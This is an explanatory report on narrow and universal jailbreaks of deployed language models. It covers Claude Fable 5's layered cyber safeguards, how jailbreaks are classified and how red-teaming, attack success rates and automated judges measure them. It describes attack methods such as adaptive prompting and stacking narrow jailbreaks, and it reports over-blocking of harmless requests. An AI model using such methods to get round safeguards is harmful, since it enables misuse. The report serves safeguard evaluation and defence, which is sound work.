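# Narrow jailbreaks that elicit restricted information from deployed language models

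## What do the safeguards on a deployed model block?

A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that answers questions, writes software and carries out longer tasks. The companies that offer these models to the public limit what the models will help with. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those limits, and a narrow jailbreak does so for only one or a few kinds of request.

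Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had used a narrow jailbreak to get it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). How serious this failure was depends on what the model was supposed to withhold, and from whom. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of this for Fable 5, though the company is describing its own product.

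Restricted information here means output that a model can produce but that its developer has decided to withhold from some or all users. It need not be secret. Much of it is in textbooks or is part of professionals' daily work, and the developer may make it available to some customers but not others.

### How a request passes through the safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a deployed model (one in use outside the laboratory) from giving harmful help. Developers use several layers of safeguards. Anthropic calls this "defense in depth" and acknowledges that no single layer is perfect.

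Before any text reaches a model, access controls determine which version of the model a user can reach. Anthropic's (2026) system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of them, and at launch it went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have the same hacking abilities as Mythos.

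A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that runs alongside the main model, then checks the request for signs of misuse. Classifiers also check the model's outputs, which matters when a harmless-looking question leads to a harmful answer. If a classifier detects a problem, it stops the main model from responding. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competitor.

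The developer also trains the main model itself to decline dangerous requests, which is called refusal training. The two layers back each other up, since a classifier can still block the answer if a prompt overcomes the refusal training.

The last layer works after the conversation is over. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days and analyses it for patterns of misuse. Checking one request at a time would miss attacks spread over many unremarkable requests. Anthropic says it will not train new models on this data and that it logs all human access to it.

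### Why cybersecurity is hard to restrict

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to attack it. For example, a website might reset a customer's password without checking who asked. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. In this case, it would request the reset and take over the account.

The programmer who will fix the missing check and the thief who will exploit it do the same work to find it. People in the field call this dual use. Their work starts to differ when it comes to writing an exploit, but defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real or to test a repair, and penetration testers attack systems for a living, with the owner's permission.

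In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic argued that vulnerability finding is too important to defenders to block altogether. It cited a long-standing view among security specialists, shared by the US government, that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. This argument assumes that whoever finds a flaw will tell the software's maker and wait for a repair, but a company serving the general public cannot know that its users will do so. Anthropic does acknowledge that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or by studying the patch that fixes the flaw. Its approach is to allow much vulnerability finding but block the automatic generation of exploits.

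The wording of a request often gives a classifier little evidence of whether the request is harmful. Anthropic writes that, for much of this work, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A user can easily claim authorisation they don't have. Access controls check the person or organisation instead of the prompt, but they help only where the developer can vet people.

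### Four categories of cyber request

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to sort requests into four categories. The table gives the July 2026 version, which the company says may change.

| Category | Anthropic's reason | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Offers far more to attackers than to defenders | Ransomware; developing malware | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | High potential for harm, yet part of security professionals' daily work | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block, until better controls can limit access to trusted users |
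| Low-risk dual use | Tends towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Debugging; installing patches | Allow; a block is probably an error |

The trade publication IT Brief New Zealand described the options for handling a request as allowing, monitoring or blocking it.

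Anthropic set these boundaries by weighing help against harm, and another company could reasonably draw them elsewhere. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as covertly moving data out of a system or evading security software. Anthropic blocks these anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign. The scheme does not cover game cheating, automated captcha solving or fraud that involves no hacking. Other classifiers handle some of these, and Anthropic does not regard all of them as harmful.

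Anthropic splits vulnerability finding between two of the categories, and this split matters most for the Amazon case. "High-uplift" finding counts as high-risk dual use. Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow, so high-uplift finding means finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can also find counts as low-risk dual use. The reasoning is that if any attacker could find a flaw with a rival product, withholding it protects nobody and deprives defenders of a chance to fix it. But if only Fable 5 can find a flaw, the safeguard may be all that keeps an attacker from learning of it.

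A later model in the same line gives some sense of the proportions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that an unnamed security firm checked the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found against other leading models. One in six were bugs that every other model the firm tested had missed. That sixth is roughly what Anthropic means by high uplift, and the other five sixths would be closer to the low-risk category. The figure is second-hand and comes from a single firm, so it is little more than an illustration.

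This line is clear in principle but hard to apply. A request to look for flaws in code reads the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that would take a top specialist weeks to find, and nobody knows which until the search is over. A classifier on outputs has more information, but it would still have to judge what every other available model could have found. That changes with each new release, so a vulnerability can move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one when a competitor's model catches up with Fable 5. A developer that wants to be sure of stopping the rare high-uplift finding therefore has to block many ordinary findings too.

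### The safety margin

A classifier can err by blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). For a given classifier, the developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A classifier that blocks only what looks plainly dangerous might stop 15 of the 20, along with 30 harmless requests. If the same classifier were set to block anything doubtful, it might stop 19, along with 400 harmless requests. The stricter setting lets through one harmful request instead of five, but it blocks more than ten times as many harmless ones. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all the requests that a cautious classifier blocks are harmless.

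Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin overlaps considerably with the low-risk dual-use category, which is why the table lists Anthropic as both allowing many requests in that category and blocking a large fraction. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material that was unlikely to do harm.

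Anthropic's descriptions of what its classifiers block do not quite agree. In its 30 June post, Anthropic says that the classifiers block ambiguous requests, and gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example. In its July post, it says that it does not seek to block all vulnerability finding. Both can be true if the classifiers have a wide margin and block some requests that Anthropic would like to allow. But a user or government official could not tell from the published categories whether a particular search for vulnerabilities should be allowed.

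Anthropic said in August that it had launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, even though it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users. It is hard to imagine such a broad block on requests about code, because people use the model to write software.

At launch Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This says less than it seems to about cybersecurity. The figure covers biology, chemistry and distillation as well, and it does not separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security flaws. Someone who reviews code for vulnerabilities all day would run into the classifiers far more often. (What false positives cost such people becomes important when a company has to repair a jailbreak.)

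Fable 5 usually passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user is notified. Anthropic says this is for convenience, since an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. A user whose search for vulnerabilities triggers the classifier may therefore still get a list of vulnerabilities from the weaker model. The classifier withholds only the help that Fable 5 can give and Opus 4.8 cannot or will not, which fits Anthropic's focus on uplift. An attacker gains something by getting past the classifier only when the request needs that extra help.

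### What later models changed

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, Anthropic began letting users at every level of access find vulnerabilities in source code, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec reports that its classifiers block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, and that blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false positives or more false negatives. It is impossible to tell which from the count alone, so treating the drop as an improvement depends on accepting Anthropic's claim about robustness.

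Access controls have also expanded over the same period. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Enterprise customers who have not gone through the cyber programme can still use the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. The product limits what these customers can do with the model.

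OpenAI uses much the same layers. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop suspicious activity in progress. The standard version handles defensive work such as secure code review (Android Central, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*) but refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits, which only demonstrate that a flaw is real (eWeek, *GPT-6 Astra*). Full access went first to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. All of this predates the November update, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may since have changed what the safeguards block.

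At both companies, then, the safeguards for ordinary users draw their firmest line between examining code for flaws and building the means to attack it. The safeguards on Fable 5 in June were stricter. Some prompts that would have counted as jailbreaks at that time, because they got the model to point out flaws in source code, would be ordinary requests to its successors.

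## What makes a jailbreak narrow?

How much a narrow jailbreak matters depends on whether it opens something dangerous or only requests in the safety margin.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June 2026, the day of the export controls, distinguishes universal from non-universal jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks get past the safeguards very broadly and open a wide range of cyber capabilities, while non-universal ones elicit some cyber information in specific circumstances. By 30 June, Anthropic had split non-universal jailbreaks into two types.

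### Anthropic's three types

All possible requests can be ordered from plainly benign to plainly harmful. The classifiers block everything past a certain point in this order. The blocked requests start with a safety margin, followed by ambiguous requests and then, at the far end, the core of harmful behaviour.

- **Minor jailbreak:** the request gets past the classifiers, but it lies within the safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to do harm.
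- **Narrow harmful jailbreak:** the request reaches the harmful core, but the technique opens only one specific behaviour there. Anthropic considers these typically low to moderate in severity, since the narrowness limits the attacker.
- **Universal jailbreak:** the technique opens an entire class of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. On 30 June it said that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far, including the one in the Amazon report, were minor, and that nobody had found a universal one.

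Anthropic writes that a minor jailbreak may sometimes reach the ambiguous requests in the middle of the line, but the caption to its diagram puts minor jailbreaks inside the margin. The difference matters because Anthropic's example of an ambiguous request is finding security vulnerabilities. The caption's definition is safer to use, since "minor" then covers only requests that the developer already thought were probably harmless.

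What counts as minor also changes when the developer narrows the margin, as Anthropic did in August for Fable 5's biology classifier.

### An example with 20 tasks

Suppose a system blocks 20 tasks, of which 12 are harmful and 8 are in the safety margin. Technique A unblocks one task in the margin, so it is a minor jailbreak. Technique B unblocks one harmful task, so it is a narrow harmful jailbreak. Technique C unblocks 11 of the 12 harmful tasks, so it is a universal jailbreak even though one remains blocked.

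A and B each open one of the 20 tasks, so counting tasks would not distinguish them. A technique that opened all eight tasks in the margin would be eight times as broad as B but still minor. A technique that opens five of the 12 harmful tasks is harder to classify, because that is more than one specific behaviour but hardly an entire class, and Anthropic gives no number at which a jailbreak becomes universal.

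The count also depends on how finely the list divides tasks. "Finding vulnerabilities" could be one task, or each kind of flaw could be a separate task. If someone split B's single task into ten smaller ones, B would open ten of 21 harmful tasks without having changed.

Breadth matters most when an attack has several steps. Suppose an attacker must complete five different tasks from the 12 harmful ones in sequence, and cannot do any of them without the model. B helps with at most one step. C helps with all five unless they include the task that is still blocked. If the five tasks are chosen at random from the 12, the chances are as follows.

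| Harmful tasks the technique opens (of 12) | Chance that all five steps are open |
|---|---|
| 12 | 100% |
| 11 (technique C) | 58% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 9 | 16% |
| 6 | Under 1% |
| 1 (technique B) | 0% |

A technique that opens half of the harmful tasks is therefore almost useless for this kind of attack.

Real attackers would do better than the table suggests. They can choose an attack that suits the jailbreak they have, and do some of the steps themselves or with other tools. They can also collect narrow jailbreaks. Five techniques like B, each unlocking a different step, would work as well as C for this attack. Assessors using the draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July can account for this by raising the rating of a jailbreak that becomes materially worse in combination with other known ones. Some harms also take only one step. A narrow technique that gets the model to reveal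 a serious, unknown flaw in software that millions of people use could do great harm even though the other 11 tasks are still blocked.

The argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks comes mainly from work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), which introduced Anthropic's classifier system, describes what a non-expert would need from a model to do something that normally takes an expert. The information has to be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check it. The model also has to answer the vast majority of the distinct questions that come up along the way, in specific detail. Unlike a narrow jailbreak, a universal one provides all of this.

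This reasoning seems weaker for cyberattacks. Someone who asks for an exploit can often test it by running it, and many people who would want one already have some of the skills.

### Other ways to be narrow

Anthropic's three types differ in how many tasks a technique unlocks and how harmful those tasks are. People also call a jailbreak narrow or limited for other reasons, and a technique can be narrow in one respect and broad in another.

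A jailbreak can be narrow in the tasks it gets help with or in the targets it works against. One technique might get a model to look for only one kind of flaw, but in any website's code. Another might get help with every stage of an attack, but only against one program. Anthropic's draft scale combines tasks, targets and types of attack on a single axis for breadth, where a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. This keeps the scale simple, but it could give these two techniques similar scores even though defenders would respond to them quite differently.

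**Models.** A universal jailbreak of one company's model may not work on another's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, compared the building blocks of jailbreaks on the two models the researchers managed to break, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Some raised the success rate on both models and in every subject tested, while others helped only with certain combinations of model and subject.

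Jailbreaks vary in reliability, and a technique may work every time or one time in 20. An attacker can see a refusal and try again, though each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. A wrong answer is worse than a refusal for a novice, who cannot recognise the error. If a technique gets answers for all five steps of an attack, but each answer independently has a one in ten chance of being wrong, all five will be right only 59% of the time.

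**Skill.** The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of two models released six months apart. Testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The first took an expert ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well, so they covered a similar range of tasks, but far fewer people could have come up with the second. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects a model only while the technique stays private, since using a jailbreak can take much less skill than inventing it.

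Skill with language models is also different from skill in hacking, and Anthropic's draft scale scores them separately. A jailbreak that takes a prompting specialist to carry out might produce work that helps only beginners at hacking, while one that is trivial to carry out might speed up the work of experts.

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that its strategy for Fable 5 aimed to keep non-universal jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to produce, and use monitoring to catch attacks that succeed anyway. It thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Such a jailbreak would therefore mean that the strategy had failed if it was cheap to produce, but not otherwise.

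### How universal is "universal"?

Several organisations have defined universal jailbreaks, though their definitions differ a good deal. Any jailbreak that doesn't meet these definitions is narrow by default.

UK AISI applies the term to attacks that work across a range of malicious requests for a given model, but doesn't say how wide the range must be. Sharma and colleagues reserve it for techniques that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and elicit highly detailed answers. They tested for this by asking participants to get answers to ten set questions.

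Timm and colleagues used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A technique counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, was stricter. It required a single prompt to get answers to all five of its biosafety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation.

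Technique C, which works on 11 of 12 harmful tasks, shows how much the choice matters. The table assumes that all 12 tasks belong to one domain and that any set questions are drawn at random from them.

| Definition | What a technique must do | Is C universal? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Work across a range of malicious requests | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues, definition | Reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain | Yes, if its answers are reliable and detailed |
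| Sharma and colleagues, test | Get answers to all ten set questions | Probably not: 17% chance |
| Timm and colleagues | Succeed on at least 75% of requests in a domain | Yes, with 92% |
| OpenAI | Get answers to all five set questions with one prompt | Perhaps: 58% chance |

C is more likely to succeed with five questions than with ten because it has fewer chances to run into the one task that is still blocked. OpenAI itself reduced the number to five from the ten biology and chemistry questions in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Five hard questions may still be a tougher test than ten easy ones, and outsiders cannot compare the two because OpenAI keeps the programme's findings confidential.

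Whether a jailbreak is universal also depends on what counts as one technique. Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that cleared all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several prompts. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach or strategy, which may be automated, so the wording could presumably change from question to question. A strategy that did this could be a universal jailbreak by their definition and win only the smaller prize. OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It kept the focus on universal jailbreaks and left awards for partial wins to its own discretion.

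Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A technique that succeeds on 54 of Timm and colleagues' 72 requests counts as universal and one that succeeds on 53 does not, though an attacker would hardly notice the difference. Sharma and colleagues reported that no participant got answers to more than six of the ten questions under their stricter standard for detail. Six out of ten is not universal, but it is hard to call narrow either. When testers report how many tasks a jailbreak works on, that number is more informative than either label.

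None of these definitions requires a jailbreak to work on everything. Timm and colleagues would call a technique universal if it worked on nearly all of the requests about explosives and on nothing else. Most of the universal jailbreaks they found by combining building blocks at random worked in only one domain. Those that an expert put together worked in three or more domains more often.

Their method is also designed to skip narrow jailbreaks. They chose requests with little ordinary dual use, so a technique that worked only on requests in the safety margin would score close to zero. They also dropped any technique that failed on more than half of the first eight requests in a domain, which would almost certainly eliminate B. They found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but we can infer very little from this about how many narrow ones exist.

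### The dispute over Fable 5

The disagreement over what counts as a jailbreak became public within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure known for jailbreaking AI models, announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the claim and Anthropic's reply.

Pliny said the model had given useful information on sensitive topics, including cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and posted several screenshots as evidence. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Pliny seems to consider a jailbreak successful once the model gives useful information on a topic it is meant to refuse.

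Anthropic's spokesperson used a much stricter definition, under which a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, such as developing bioweapons or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. According to Anthropic, Pliny had only got the model to continue despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly all large language models and does not disable the classifiers. Anthropic added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already public. It had also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

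SecurityWeek does not say which model produced the other outputs. Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests, is an obvious candidate. Anthropic said in July that it does not try to prevent people from extracting its system prompts and that it publishes them itself.

Anthropic and Pliny were partly talking about different things. Anthropic counts refusal training among its safeguards, so a prompt that overcomes the model's refusals gets past a safeguard, and Pliny may well have had a jailbreak in that sense. Whether the prompt also got past the classifiers, and whether the answers could have helped anyone do serious harm, are separate questions. The public evidence on those questions consists of Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's statements, and the screenshots alone cannot show which model wrote an answer.

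Anthropic's use of the term "jailbreak" changed during June. By the standard its spokesperson gave SecurityWeek, a minor jailbreak is not a true jailbreak, since it provides no meaningful help with anything dangerous. In its 30 June post, the company classed it as the mildest type of jailbreak. Anthropic could therefore deny in early June that anyone had demonstrated a jailbreak, and say at the end of the month that the reported jailbreaks were minor, without changing its mind about the danger. A government official who read only one of these statements could easily have misunderstood the company's position.

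Other people used the word in the broad sense. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treated the restriction on creating cyberattacks as already broken. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11*, the security company 0DIN counted 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5, compared with 91 of Opus 4.8. It also blamed Pliny's post for the export controls, whereas Anthropic traces them to the Amazon report. Anthropic went through that report with the government, so its account is probably more reliable.

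0DIN's figures suggest that Fable 5 was harder to break than its predecessor, but a total count of techniques doesn't measure how much restricted information each one elicits. Eleven techniques like A would be far less worrying than one like C.

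## How do researchers test safeguards, and what do the tests show?

Researchers test safeguards by trying to make them fail. Authorised testing of this kind is called red teaming, whether people or programs do the attacking. Fable 5 went through thousands of hours of red teaming before its release, yet within days of the release a narrow jailbreak led to the export controls. The main result of the tests was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A model can pass that test and still have many narrow jailbreaks, so the later failure does not mean the tests were bad.

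### Who does the testing

A developer's red team has the most access. It can attack a model before release, with or without the safeguards, and see which layer stopped a request. It can also run ordinary tests of hacking skill with the safeguards switched on. When Anthropic did this with Fable 5, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers recognised the tasks and passed them to the older model. This is good evidence that the classifiers catch plain cyber requests, but an attacker would try to disguise such requests.

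Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff all attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic gives only the total hours for all testers, so we cannot tell how much of the work the governments did.

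An institute named in a system card has not always tested the safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that UK AISI ran the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Those tests measure how well a model can hack, not how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

Outside testers depend on the developer for early access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies, describes how this worked at Anthropic. UK AISI received an early snapshot of a model. Outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so it could try to reproduce them on both the snapshot and the final version. Anthropic said that external testers used settings under which it stored none of their data. A developer that kept the testers' prompts could train its classifiers to block those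 specific prompts, and the model would then look safer in the next test than it was.

Bug bounties, such as OpenAI's for biology, attract far more attackers than a company could hire, but participants will work on whatever wins the prize.

Public leaderboards need the least cooperation from developers, because testers can use a model much as any customer would. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested each model through its developer's API, the interface that other software uses to access the model. Such testers see what an attacker would see, but they often cannot tell which safeguard stopped them.

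### Success rates

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of tries that work. It depends heavily on what counts as a try.

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that, before launch, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get Fable 5's help with offensive cyber tasks. The attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again when blocked.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports automated attacks on Anthropic's models using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. In the adaptive attacks, an attacking model revised its prompt after seeing the target's replies. Other attacks applied the same fixed change to every request.

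The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 24 models from a November 2026 competition.

| Test | What counts as one try | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated test | One cyber task, attacked over 400 turns | Fable 5: 5.4%; Opus 4.8: 56.6% |
| Franco, strongest adaptive attack | One harmful request, attacked with a series of revised prompts | Fable 5: 5.0%; Opus 4.8: 8.5% |
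| Franco, fixed attacks | One harmful request with one fixed change | Fable 5: 0.04%; Opus 4.8: 0.17% |
| Gray Swan, November competition | One attempt by a participant | 0.3% to 11.4%, depending on the model |

Fable 5 looks about ten times as robust as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's test, but less than twice as robust under Franco's adaptive attack. The subject matter of the requests probably explains most of the difference. Anthropic tested only cyber tasks, for which Fable 5 has dedicated classifiers, while most of Franco's requests were about other subjects, such as harassment and misinformation. Franco's adaptive attack succeeded on 11.4% of the cyber requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Fable 5, a ratio of about 20 to one.

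The difficulty of the tasks also matters. Anthropic said that its test tasks were mostly simple, sometimes only encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

Repeated attempts can make a jailbreak likely to succeed even when each attempt has a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

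Gray Swan also runs its own set of jailbreaks against newly released models. For requests about chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. By the same formula, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of breaking Astra and about 12 for Neon. However, a break here means one harmful answer, which is far less than an attacker would need to build a weapon.

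Attack success rates also fall when a model refuses more often. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 gave some response to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56%. Among the attempts that got a response, the adaptive attack worked about equally often on both models (10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under this attack comes largely from declining to engage. This is a fair point about the model's training, but safeguards are meant to block requests, and an attacker who gets no answer has gained nothing. The downside is for people whose harmless requests are refused, which this measure doesn't count.

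The Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would get the highest score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index draws on four public evaluations and a fifth that the company designed to test whether models still refuse harmful requests under common kinds of attack.

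### Deciding whether an output was harmful

Large tests produce too many outputs for people to read, so researchers usually use a program to decide whether each one counts as a success.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much the choice of program matters. They tried eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models, which anyone can download, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They then judged the results in three ways:

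- A keyword check counted a response as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase.
- A trained classifier gave each response a risk score.
- A larger language model graded the responses. A refusal scored zero. Otherwise the grader rated how specific and how convincing the answer was, each from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the sum to a scale from 0 to 1. A response had to score above 0.5, so two ratings of 3 would just fail, while a 3 and a 4 would pass.

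One kind of attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by the keyword check, 94 (62.7%) by the classifier and 4 (2.7%) by the grader. It ranked first of the eight by the keyword check and the classifier, and last by the grader. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing it or providing any help.

For another kind of attack, the classifier found no successes where the grader found 56, so it wasn't simply more lenient. Without independent labels for the individual responses, it is hard to say which was wrong.

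The researchers also sent one model the same 50 requests without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none counted as a success under any of the three methods. When they sent each request 100 times and counted it as a success if any answer passed, the three success rates were 100%, 80% and 50%. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated a rate of about 42%. Repeating a request increases the chances of both a harmful answer from the model and a mistake by the judge.

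Nguyen and colleagues used only small models and did not repeat the full experiment, so we can't infer anything about Fable 5 from their percentages. But the same problem occurs in tests of the strongest models. Franco had five language models from five companies judge every apparent success. The strictest upheld 20.0% of them and the most lenient 66.5%. Franco counted an output as harmful if at least four of the five agreed, but also published the rates under other rules.

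| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, so this finding is fairly solid. Whether Fable 5.1 is more or less robust than Opus 4.8 depends on the rule. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have inflated Fable 5.1's rates somewhat.

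Reading only the start of an output also leads to errors. In a small sample of outputs that all five judges called harmful, Franco found that roughly a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway.

To measure the errors of their automated judge, Timm and colleagues had staff label 600 responses by hand and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. Its miss rate was lowest for cyber, at 11.4%, and highest for biology, at 33%.

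Misses on this scale matter because a technique counts as universal only if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. If the misses were spread evenly, a technique that really worked on all 72 would be credited with about 55 on average, so it could easily fall short. In biology it would be credited with about 48 and fail. The researchers think the misses don't affect the comparison between models. That seems likely for the weaker models, where they found plenty of jailbreaks anyway. But none of the 200 hand-labelled responses from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models was a real jailbreak, so nobody knows how many jailbreaks the program would miss on those models.

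### Hours and dollars

Researchers also measure a safeguard by the effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, which varied between two tests of Anthropic's early classifiers. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues estimated that bug bounty participants had attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding one. But the prototype blocked so many harmless requests that it was impractical to use. Anthropic then opened a less restrictive version to the public for a week in February 2025. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it, and four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The total time spent was similar in both tests, but the system, attackers and questions were different.

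The bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours of work, according to SC Media. It produced two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks, and no universal jailbreak. Hours are a crude measure of effort because a beginner's hour counts as much as an expert's.

Timm and colleagues measured money instead. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidates. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July 2026, so their results apply to the version Anthropic redeployed after the export controls.

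| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average spend per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These figures support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. The gap between the two pairs of models is large and convincing. The dollar amounts are less convincing because they depend on assumptions about how the attacker works.

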